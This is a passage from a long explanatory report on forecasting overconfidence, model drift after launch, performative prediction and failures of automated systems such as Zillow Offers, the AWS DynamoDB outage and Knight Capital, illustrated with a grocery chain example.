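Many organisations write several scenarios partly to avoid being too confident in one forecast. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, tested this on 186 people, who read one scenario, two or none before forecasting quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario raised their confidence, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not lower it compared with reading one. The number and type of scenarios did affect a separate measure of how uncertain people thought the future was, so people can apparently recognise that the future is uncertain and still feel surer of their own forecasts.

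An earlier study by Schoemaker suggested the opposite. Business students forecast figures they had chosen themselves, such as a company's profit margin, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. They knew more about their topics than Kuhn and Sniezek's psychology students did, which may explain the difference. But Schoemaker had no control group, so thinking about the question a second time may have been enough to widen the ranges.

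Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, studied a task much closer to the grocery chain's. They gave 68 business students charts of past demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast demand and make a production decision for each product. Two groups also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. The demand figures varied randomly around an average of 125 units, so the ideal forecast was always 125.

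Students' forecasts were off by an average of 16.9 units without scenarios, 24.3 with mildly worded scenarios and 23.4 with strongly worded ones. Ordinary forecasting software was off by 10.7. The students given scenarios seem to have paid attention to whichever one matched the latest movement in the chart and ignored the other. Each unit by which the last figure exceeded the average added about 1.5 units to their forecasts, compared with about 1.1 for students without scenarios. The less accurate forecasts also led to worse production decisions.

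All three groups were badly overconfident in their forecasts. For the steadier products, students without scenarios were typically about 80% sure that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, but even the best possible forecast would have come that close only 38% of the time. Scenarios did not significantly change this overconfidence, yet the students rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness. The scenarios contained no real information about demand, so better ones might have helped. Still, the result is a reason for planners not to judge a scenario exercise by how much the participants liked it.

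### Field experiments with transport experts

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three workshops with people who make such decisions professionally, including transport executives and government planners. The experts assessed investments in American roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Before seeing any scenario, they gave their recommendations and, in the first two workshops, said how confident they were. Each expert then studied one scenario in a group, and in the afternoon everyone compared the results from all the scenarios.

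Average confidence hardly changed. In the second workshop it was 0.811 before and 0.814 after, on a scale where 1 means certain. But the experts changed 69% of their 285 judgments, revising either the recommendation or how sure they were of it, and the changes in confidence cancelled out. In the first workshop they changed 55% of 343 judgments.

Studying a single scenario pushed judgments towards investments that suited it. In the second workshop, when experts changed their minds about an investment their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes favoured the investment, compared with 47% for all investments. The explanation effect would predict this, although the experts may also have learned something from the discussion. The judgments they held most confidently were about half as likely to change as the others. If the most confident experts are also the most overconfident,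 scenarios have less influence on the judgments that most need correcting.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between investment options ranging from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for a type of infrastructure. After they saw several scenarios, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%. Scenario work may improve a decision without making anyone less confident, since a flexible plan is easier to correct. Nobody can yet say whether these recommendations were better, because the plans cover three decades. The workshops also had no control group, so some experts might have changed their answers anyway.

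### Executives, ChatGPT and Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, tested how advice from a language model affects managers' forecasts. About 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of chip-maker Nvidia's recent share prices and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. Half then discussed the share with peers and half consulted ChatGPT, before everyone made a second forecast.

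Çelebi's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025), a news article on the experiment, reports that the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while the group that talked to peers lowered its forecasts by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts turned out to be less accurate than its first, while the peer group's had become more accurate. ChatGPT users were also more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's detailed, assured answers impressed the executives, whereas people talking to peers didn't want to look naive.

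The accuracy result is weaker than it may seem for a study of this size. Everyone forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead, so the forecasts were far from 300 independent tests. If the shares had risen more than anyone expected, the optimists would have been more accurate. The shift towards optimism doesn't depend on what the shares did later, but it may depend on the chart, which showed a steep rise. Decimals are a rough measure of confidence, because participants may have copied them from ChatGPT's answer. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no current market data, and a newer model that can look up the news might give different advice.

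### Later evidence on AI advice

Studies of the models' own forecasts have had mixed results. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models overestimate how much recent trends in share prices will continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic and their ranges too narrow, which is consistent with what happened to the executives. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) also found recurring reasoning errors in four AI systems, but reported that the systems could beat the market with proper guidance and supervision.

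*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in the calibration of the models' football forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The models were also right more often when they were more confident, picking the correct result in 73.1% of their most confident forecasts and 49.8% of their least confident ones.

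People may become overconfident when they use a model's answers. In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about tiny visual details in films, choosing questions that the AI would usually get wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, 812 people also rated their confidence, and some of them earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

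| | Without AI advice | With AI advice available |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, no money at stake | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| Average confidence, money at stake | 37.7 | 73.5 |
| Correct answers, no money at stake | 28% | 10% |
| Correct answers, money at stake | 33% | 17% |

The researchers picked questions that the AI would fail, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show how AI advice affects accuracy in general. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people couldn't reliably tell when the advice was bad. Financial incentives led them to consult the AI a little less and answer more accurately, but they remained about as confident.

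*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a contrary result. In this experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw probabilities that were more cautious than the AI's accuracy justified. The typical gap between this group's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies shrank from roughly 25 to 20 percentage points. Groups that saw only the AI's verdicts, or probabilities that matched its accuracy, did not become better calibrated. Displaying cautious probabilities can therefore make people less overconfident, at least in the laboratory. It is not yet known whether a cautious dashboard would do the same for managers.

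### From the analyst to the board

The people who approve a plan often know less about the model behind it than the people who built the model. The analyst who built the strawberry price model notes on page 12 of her report that it leaves out the season. The head of pricing condenses the report into one slide, with the claim that a price cut will raise daily profit from 300 to 360 per shop. The board sees only the slide, so its members do not learn about the omission and cannot question it.

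Koehler and Harvey's *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers* provides some indirect evidence that being further from the work makes people more confident in it. In the first experiment, people tried to identify countries, and observers then judged how likely the answers were to be correct. The observers were more confident in the answers than the people who had given them. The difference was much smaller when the task was to date historical events, so the effect may not carry over to business plans.

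Experts can reduce this overconfidence by telling decision-makers about their doubts. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that experts owe decision-makers a candid account of what they do and don't know, but that scientists often hesitate to give one. Decision-makers may not welcome such candour, since sounding certain can help them win an argument.

Managers also have an incentive to follow the software even when they doubt it, because they can point to the test if the plan fails. A manager who overrules the software and fails has to explain why she thought she knew better. Several managers may therefore approve a plan that each privately doubts. This argument is based on incentives, not experiments, and the effect is probably weaker in companies that treat honest mistakes leniently.

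People who have paid for a model have an incentive to trust it. An executive who has spent 2 million on a digital twin will find it awkward to report that its forecasts are poor, and the team that runs it could lose its budget. Fannie Mae itself published the 2002 paper that called the risk of insolvency at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac "effectively zero". That doesn't prove the paper's conclusion was insincere. Still, a company would do well to have someone who neither bought nor built the model check its forecasts.

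### Measuring overconfidence

The person who checks the forecasts needs to write them down before each launch, with a range, a date and the figure that will be used to judge the forecast. Suppose the grocery chain makes 20 unrelated changes in a year and gives a 90% interval for each, meaning a range that should contain the actual result nine times out of ten. About 18 results should fall inside their intervals. If only 14 do, the coverage is 70%. This could be bad luck, but true 90% intervals would produce six or more misses only about 1% of the time. Three misses in ten forecasts would be much weaker evidence, because three or more would occur 7% of the time.

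The chain can use the coverage to correct its next forecasts. On a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the forecast, and a 70% interval extends 1.04. The chain's intervals should therefore be about 1.6 times as wide (1.64/1.04). A forecast of 90 to 110 units should have been roughly 84 to 116.

This correction assumes that some results fell above their intervals and others below. If all six fell below, the forecasts were probably too optimistic, and the chain should lower them before it widens the intervals. This pattern would be likely if the software had picked each plan for its high score.

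The chain can check probabilities in a similar way. If analysts gave each of 25 plans an 80% chance of raising profit and only 15 did, managers should read the next "80%" as closer to 60%.

Good coverage or calibration doesn't make a forecast useful. An interval from zero to a million boxes will always contain the result, so the chain should also record how wide its intervals are. In the blood cell experiment, half of the cells were cancerous, so anyone who answered "50%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help to a doctor.

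The forecasts also have to be reasonably independent. If 20 shops try the same price cut during one heatwave, all 20 forecasts may be wrong for the same reason.

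## How a model goes out of date after launch

A model whose forecasts were well calibrated in its first year can be badly wrong in its second, even if the software hasn't changed. Some changes in customers, prices or competitors break a system overnight, but drift gradually makes it less accurate without producing an error message.

### What can change

Sometimes only the inputs change, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose the grocery chain has a model that uses customers' age and past spending to predict who will use a coupon, and then opens shops beside a university. Students may use coupons just as other customers of the same age and spending always have, but the old data included so few such customers that the model predicts poorly for them.

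In label shift, the frequency of each outcome changes. Suppose an online shop's software flags 90% of fraudulent orders and 2% of honest ones. When 1% of orders are fraudulent, 31% of flagged orders are fraud. If a gang discovers the shop and the fraud rate rises to 5%, that share rises to 70%, even though fraudulent orders look the same as before. Staff who still treat a flag as a weak warning will let too many of these orders through.

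In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) use the term concept drift for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, a gym may have learned that members who stop visiting will soon cancel. After it launches online classes, many members who stay away are still happy with their membership, so the same attendance record is a weaker sign that someone will cancel.

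### A limit on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how often a model that makes yes-or-no predictions will be wrong under new conditions. In simplified notation, it is

new error ≤ old error + D/2 + S + λ

- The old error is the share of predictions that are wrong under the old conditions. A good test estimates this.
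- D, the divergence, measures how much the new inputs differ from the old ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. It counts only differences that could matter to this type of model, by comparing how often two such models would disagree on the old and the new inputs.
- S allows for chance, because the company has to estimate D from limited samples.
- λ is the error under the old conditions plus the error under the new ones, for whichever single model of this type has the lowest total. If even that model does badly, the company can't expect to find a good one by training on old data.

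A company can estimate D without knowing any outcomes. It mixes old and new records and trains a second, somewhat more flexible model to tell them apart. D is 0 if the best such model is right half the time, which is no better than chance, and 0.4 if it is right 60% of the time. With a D of 0.4, an old error of 5% and a λ of 2%, the limit is 27% plus S.

λ is harder to estimate, because that takes outcomes from the new conditions. In the gym example, the inputs haven't changed, so D is 0 and the second model finds nothing. But if the right prediction has changed for 30% of members, λ is at least 30%.

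The limit is also very loose. S equals 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/p))/m), where m is the number of records in each sample, v measures how flexible the type of model is, and p is the accepted chance that the limit fails. For a fairly simple model with v = 10, samples of 10,000 records and p = 5%, S alone is 57 percentage points. The formula is therefore more useful as a checklist than for calculating an error rate.

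### Rising profit and hidden demand

Suppose average demand in one of the grocery chain's shops rises from 100 to 140 units a day, perhaps because a competitor closes, while the standard deviation stays at 20. Under its order rule, the software keeps ordering 117 units.

Each unit sold earns 4 and each leftover unit loses 1, so the daily profit is

4 × sold − (117 − sold) = 5 × sold − 117

The average number sold is average demand minus unmet demand. On a bell curve, the average unmet demand is

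20 × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))], with z = (order − average demand)/20

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. With an order of 117 and average demand of 140, z is −1.15 and the unmet demand is 20 × (0.206 + 1.15 × 0.875), or 24.2 units. So the shop sells 115.8 units and makes 5 × 115.8 − 117, or 462.

| Daily average | Demand 100, order 117 | Demand 140, order 117 | Demand 140, order 157 |
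|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 97.8 | 115.8 | 137.8 |
| Units left over | 19.2 | 1.2 | 19.2 |
| Unmet demand | 2.2 | 24.2 | 2.2 |
| Days sold out | 20% | 87% | 20% |
| Profit | 372 | 462 | 532 |

Profit rises by 24% and waste almost disappears, so a manager who monitors either figure will probably conclude that the software is working well. Yet the right order would earn the shop another 70 a day, or 14,000 a day across all 200 shops if the same thing happened in each.

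Most of the change doesn't appear in the sales records, because a shop can't sell more than it has in stock. Demand rose by 40 units, but sales rose by only 18. Sales also became much steadier, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, because the shop sells exactly 117 units on most days.

If the software recalculates both figures from sales each week, its next order is 115.8 + 0.84 × 4.5, or about 120. The larger order reveals a little more demand, so the following order is about 122. Even without random variation, the order takes five weeks to reach 131 and eventually settles near 147 instead of 157. Recalculating still helps, because by that point the shop loses only about 4 a day.

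A better method treats a sold-out day as evidence that demand was at least 117. The shop now has stock left on only 12.5% of days. If demand follows a bell curve, 117 is therefore 1.15 standard deviations below the mean. If the standard deviation is still 20, average demand is about 117 + 1.15 × 20 = 140. The chain could check the standard deviation by overstocking a few shops for a week or two.

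### Predictions that change the outcome

A model can also cause a shift itself. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative if acting on them influences the outcome. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Suppose a group of borrowers would default 10% of the time without any surcharge, and the surcharge for each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real risk. If the bank predicts 10%, then 15% default. After retraining its model on this result, the bank predicts 15%, but 17.5% default. With each retraining, the predictions move closer to 20%, where they would match the actual default rate.

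Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when retraining no longer changes it, but a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. In this example, the bank's surcharge now causes half of the defaults, yet anyone who compares the predictions with the outcomes will conclude that the model is accurate.

Retraining settles down if the outcomes react weakly enough to the model. Perdomo and colleagues use ε for the strength of this reaction, meaning how far the data can shift, in Wasserstein distance, for each unit of change in the model's parameters. They prove that retraining approaches a single stable point if

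ε < γ/β

γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.5 in the bank example.

When people react too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never produce a stable model. Suppose a navigation app predicts each morning whether the ring road will be jammed, and every driver believes it. If the app predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road is clear. If the app then learns from that day and predicts a clear road, everyone takes it and it jams. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which the model alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

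Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies strong feedback in a simpler setting. He assumes that the average outcome is a stable part, which doesn't depend on the model, plus k times the current prediction. He also adds a penalty δ for large predictions, which makes the next prediction

(stable part + k × current prediction)/(1 + δ)

This settles from any starting point exactly when k is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it settle however strong the feedback is.

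But the penalty also distorts the forecast. Suppose the grocery chain gives more shelf space to products with higher predicted sales, and a product sells 50 units plus 1.2 times the prediction. Without the penalty, predictions that start at 60 rise to 122, then 196, and in theory keep rising forever. With the penalty set at δ = 1, they settle at 62.5, but the shop then sells 125 units, twice the prediction. If the feedback is equally strong for all products, the predictions stay proportional to the part of sales that doesn't depend on them, so the chain could use them to rank products but not to decide how much stock to order.

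Hardt also shows how to skip most of the retraining. The bank's predictions went from 10% to 15% to 17.5%. The second change was half the first, so k is 0.5. The stable part is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, and the stable point is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20%. The shortcut fails if something else changes between the updates, which is likely in a real business.

### Zillow Offers

The American property website Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars when its forecasts of house prices turned out to be less reliable than it had thought. Through Zillow Offers, it bought homes from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Each purchase depended on a forecast of the home's resale price. No AI agent made these deals, but one that relied on the same forecasts would have had the same problem.

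In its third-quarter 2021 results, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It predicted a further loss of $240–265 million, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the company bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032, so the write-down came to about $31,000 for each home bought.

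Zillow's management told investors on an earnings call that its confidence in its approach had rested on historical data and simulations. The company had aimed to keep its average result within 2% of break-even, but that average swung from a gain of 5.76% to an expected loss of 5–7%.

The pandemic probably contributed. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* quotes a housing economist as saying "COVID broke our models", and the telephone company's twin had also misjudged behaviour under lockdown. But the errors differed from place to place. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reports that a Bank of America review of more than 300 of the homes found that Zillow had vastly overpaid in some cities.

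Forecast errors explain only part of the loss, because managers decided how much money to stake on the forecasts. Zillow's inventory grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3,758 million nine months later, according to its balance sheet. Overvaluing the whole inventory by 6% would have cost the company about $29 million at the first date and $225 million at the second.

Zillow also bought homes faster than it could renovate and resell them. AP's *Zillow to stop home-flipping amid pricing 'unpredictability'* reports that two weeks before announcing the closure, Zillow had stopped buying homes for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog caused by shortages of labour and supplies. A backlog makes forecasting harder because the company has to predict sale prices further ahead, for example nine months instead of three.

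Closing the service was a management decision too. Chief executive Rich Barton said expanding it would make the company's earnings and balance sheet too volatile. Three months later, Zillow (2022) told shareholders it was selling the remaining homes faster, and on better terms, than it had projected. The company's forecasts had apparently gone from too optimistic to too pessimistic. This change fits Barton's complaint about unpredictability better than it fits a tendency to overpay.

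### Detecting drift

The quickest check compares recent inputs with those from before the launch, either one variable at a time or with a second model trained to distinguish old records from new. It doesn't need outcomes, so it can run every day, but it can miss concept drift completely.

Lafrance and colleagues demonstrated this with a machine-learning model that used survey answers to predict whether technology workers had sought treatment for a mental health condition. They built a simulation of the survey data, which they called a digital twin, to generate new answers. They then gradually weakened the link between reporting that a condition interfered with work and seeking treatment, as might happen if more people turned to self-help.

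When the link was half as strong, the model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) was about 0.69, down from 0.78. Out of every 100 people it predicted had sought treatment, about 31 had not, up from 22. The researchers had set 0.70 as the lowest acceptable precision, and the model typically fell below that once the link had weakened by about a third. The one-third figure is only a rough guide, because its 95% interval ran from 21% to 44%.

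Three kinds of input monitor gave no reliable warning. One raised occasional alerts, but the first came when the link had weakened by only 5% and precision had hardly changed, and later alerts didn't correspond to the size of the drift. The experiment shows that a lack of alerts from an input monitor is weak evidence that a model still works. It doesn't show how often monitors miss real drift, because the researchers designed the drift to leave the inputs unchanged.

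Tracking the model's errors is more direct, but the outcomes may arrive late. If a bank makes 1,000 loans a month and needs a year to learn who defaults, it will have made 12,000 loans before it can fully judge the first month's. Missed early payments give a faster signal, as long as they still predict default as well as they used to. The bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, just as the shop's sales records don't include the customers who found an empty shelf.

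Sensitive monitors also raise false alarms. The model in the survey experiment had 22 inputs. If a team tests each input separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, it has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm per round, assuming the tests are independent. After a few weeks, staff may well stop reading the alarms.

The grocery chain could count sold-out days instead. Before the rise in demand, a shop sold out about one day in five. If an alarm went off whenever a shop sold out on at least six days in a week, the chain would get about four false alarms a year across its 200 shops. After the rise, the alarm would go off in 79% of weeks in each affected shop. Lowering the threshold to four days would raise that to 99% but also produce more than 300 false alarms a year. These figures assume that days and shops are independent, but a heatwave could set off many alarms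 at once.

### Retraining and its dangers

A company that finds drift can retrain the model on newer data, though this can also make the model worse. OFHEO never retrained its stress-test model.

The company first has to decide how much old data to keep. Suppose a shop never runs out of stock, so its sales records show its full demand, and average demand rose from 100 to 140 units a week ago. If the software averages the past week and the year before it, weighting every day equally, it estimates demand at about 101. If it uses only the past week, its estimate is right on average but typically off by about 8 units. Using only the past week is therefore better after a rise of 40 units, but worse after a rise of 2, when the longer average would be only about 2 units too low.

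Ben-David and colleagues analyse a compromise in which training minimises

α × error on new data + (1 − α) × error on old data

The best α depends on how many old and new records there are and how much the two sets differ. In a sentiment classification test, intermediate values of α worked better than using only old data, only new data, or equal weights for every record.

Retraining can also teach a model something temporary or false. If the software learns from a heatwave, it will order too much when the weather cools. If a faulty till records sales twice, the software will treat the duplicates as real demand, and each automatic update will carry the mistake into the orders. Someone should check unusual data before the model learns from them, even if that delays the update.

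A related danger is retraining a model partly on its own output, as can happen with language models. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) reports proofs that such retraining still converges if the amount of generated data is small enough. This gives companies a reason to label AI-written reports and customer replies, so that they can limit how many go into the next model's training data.

The order software's 10,000 clean runs don't show that a retrained version will work. If the chain retrains the software every week, it will use 52 versions a year and need a test short enough to run on each one. The test should include recent days that weren't in the new version's training data, and old emergencies that it may no longer handle correctly.

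### When to check a twin again

Digital twins go out of date too, even if they keep receiving data. A twin may have exact stock figures for each shop today and still use last year's assumptions about how customers react to prices. Checking everything against reality is expensive, so it would help to know which forecasts are most likely to fail.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems*, propose observing the real system again where a risk score is highest. The score combines the digital twin's recent errors, the disagreement between several versions of the twin, and an estimate of how errors spread.

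How errors spread matters because a twin uses each predicted step to predict the next. Suppose each weekly step adds an error of 1 unit to whatever carries over from the previous week. If half of the previous error carries over, the total never exceeds 2 units. If the previous error instead grows by 20% each week, the total reaches about 26 units after ten weeks. The first week's errors are the same in both cases, so a monitor that checks only recent errors can't distinguish them.

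Nguyen and Nguyen tested the score on simulated networks of 8 to 64 units. They measured how well it ranked the forecasts that would fail above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In large networks of oscillators, which influence each other's rhythm, the score's result was 0.13 higher than that of a comparable monitor without information on how errors spread. The gain was 0.09 when the pattern of connections was also new. There was no improvement in networks where disturbances die out on their own.

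The gain in the other networks may not come from the new monitor itself. When the researchers gave the comparison monitor the same information about spreading errors, the difference shrank to about 0.04, too small to rule out chance. The method also missed the researchers' target of a clear improvement in every type of network, and nobody has shown that it works on a twin of a company.

A second experiment suggests that a company should check a twin's choices as well as its forecasts. The twin had to pick one change to a network, such as removing a connection, from a list. In the oscillator networks, picking the change with the best predicted result worked almost as well as knowing the true results, even though the forecasts contained errors. Picking the change whose effects a simplified twin could forecast most accurately did worse than picking at random. A twin may therefore rank options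 well despite imperfect forecasts, and a company that favours the options its twin forecasts most accurately may choose a poor one.

The grocery chain could use a risk score to decide where to count stock and watch customers each week. If it can visit 20 of its 200 shops, it might choose the 15 with the highest scores and 5 others at random. The random visits will find fewer problems, but they can reveal problems that the score misses.

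## How automated execution fails in unforeseen conditions

A brittle system can fail within seconds of meeting a condition its designers didn't plan for, whereas drift usually gives a company weeks or months to notice a problem. When software carries out the plan, the damage may be large before anyone checks. The best-documented cases involve fixed rules, not AI.

### A forest planted for the expected fires

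In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle argue that optimisation can make a system brittle. Their example is a simplified forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square either holds a tree or is empty. When a spark lands on a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The forester knows where sparks usually land and leaves some squares empty as firebreaks to maximise the average number of surviving trees.

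The best layouts have many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. In the simulations, trees still covered more than 90% of the grid after an average fire. But these layouts leave a few large, unbroken patches of trees where the forester expects no sparks.

A smaller, invented forest makes the trade-off easy to calculate. It is a strip of 100 hectares, half in the west and half in the east, and 90% of sparks land in the west. The forester can afford enough firebreaks to make 12 patches. The average loss is lowest with nine small patches in the west and three large ones in the east:

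0.9 × 50/9 + 0.1 × 50/3 ≈ 6.7 hectares

| Hectares burnt | Nine patches west, three east | Six patches on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Average, if 90% of sparks land in the west | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Average, if 90% of sparks land in the east | 15.6 | 8.3 |
| Largest possible fire | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Largest possible fire with one firebreak missing | 33.3 | 16.7 |

The optimised layout saves 1.7 hectares per fire when the forecast is right but loses an extra 7.2 if the pattern reverses. The grid forest has the same weakness. If the forester plans for sparks concentrated in one area but they land evenly, large fires become more common than small ones.

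Carlson and Doyle write that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system", and a company differs from the forest in important ways. One is that the forester cares only about average yield. Newman, Girvan and Farmer gave the forester a stronger dislike of big losses in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002). On a larger grid, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with even more caution, and the largest fires became much rarer. They expect the smaller patches to limit the damage from missing firebreaks and unexpected sparks too, but didn't test this. So a company may be able to become much more robust while giving up little average performance, if its trade-offs resemble the forest's.

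The model also fits real forests poorly. In Newman and colleagues' solution, fires at least 100 times as large are about 1,000 times as rare, but in real forests they are closer to ten times as rare.

A company also has many decision-makers. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divides the forest among self-interested owners. As the number of owners grew, the firebreaks matched the pattern of lightning less closely, but the forest stayed fairly robust, partly because neighbours ended up cooperating. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) finds a trade-off between performance and robustness in a wider class of systems. The finding covers only networks with linear dynamics, where doubling a disturbance doubles the response, and few organisations behave that way.

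The theory explains how a well-designed system can be fragile. Some brittle systems are just badly maintained.

### AWS and the deleted plan

In October 2025, software failed at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, even though AWS had designed it to survive breakdowns. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the automation that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other services need. Programs look up these addresses in DNS, the internet's address directory. Nothing in AWS's description involves AI.

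A component called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan, which listed the machines that should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, worked independently in separate locations and applied the plans. If one copy broke down, the others could carry on. On the night of 19 October, this happened:

1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and began to apply it to one address after another. It made this check only once, at the start.
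2. Unusual delays forced it to keep retrying. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans.
3. A faster Enactor applied one of the newer plans to every address, then started a clean-up to delete plans that were much older.
4. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and the address no longer led to any machine.

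The slow Enactor made its check before a long delay, then applied its plan without checking again. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | New connections to DynamoDB began to fail |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers traced the problem to the address records |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes restored some internal services and tools that the engineers needed for the repair |
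| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finished restoring the records, and all customers could connect again by 2:40 |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers began restarting the software that manages AWS's physical servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | Customers could start some new virtual servers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switched off an automatic safeguard that was removing healthy machines |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ended |

DynamoDB was back in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. AWS's management software has to renew a "lease" on each physical server every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

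Suppose 1,000 servers request a lease at once. The software handles 20 requests a minute, in order, and each request expires after 10 minutes. The first 200 succeed. The other 800 expire, and the servers send new requests, which join the queue behind the expired ones. If the software still processes the expired requests, it takes 40 minutes to reach the new ones, which have also expired by then, so it runs at full capacity without granting any more leases. If someone empties the queue and admits 200 servers at a time, the remaining 800 get their leases in 40 minutes.

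AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. After several attempts, its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back 74 minutes later.

The automatic safeguard caused further trouble by testing new machines before their network connections were ready. It wrongly classified healthy machines as failed and took them out of service. AWS had also designed its customer support site to bypass an internal account service if that service failed to respond. This time the service responded with invalid data, so the bypass did not activate and the site locked out legitimate customers.

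### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012, order-routing software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, followed fixed rules and sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the company by the SEC, the US financial regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

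The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once the customer had all the shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares. It didn't retest Power Peg afterwards, and nobody noticed that the function would no longer stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled.

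In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. The technician who installed the code missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation.

The programme began on 1 August. Seven servers handled its orders correctly, but on the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after customers had received their shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

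Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

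Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. The SEC also describes an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using weekend test data after the market opened on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider more broadly how to stop others from sending bad orders.

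### How losses grow with response time

If an automated error does damage at a rate r(t), the total loss is the sum of that rate over every moment until the system stops. This equals the average rate multiplied by the total time. The time has three parts, because people have to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the system:

loss ≈ average rate of damage × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

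Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. Senior staff saw the position at the opening, but Knight spent most of the 45 minutes finding out what was wrong and trying to fix it while the router was still connected.

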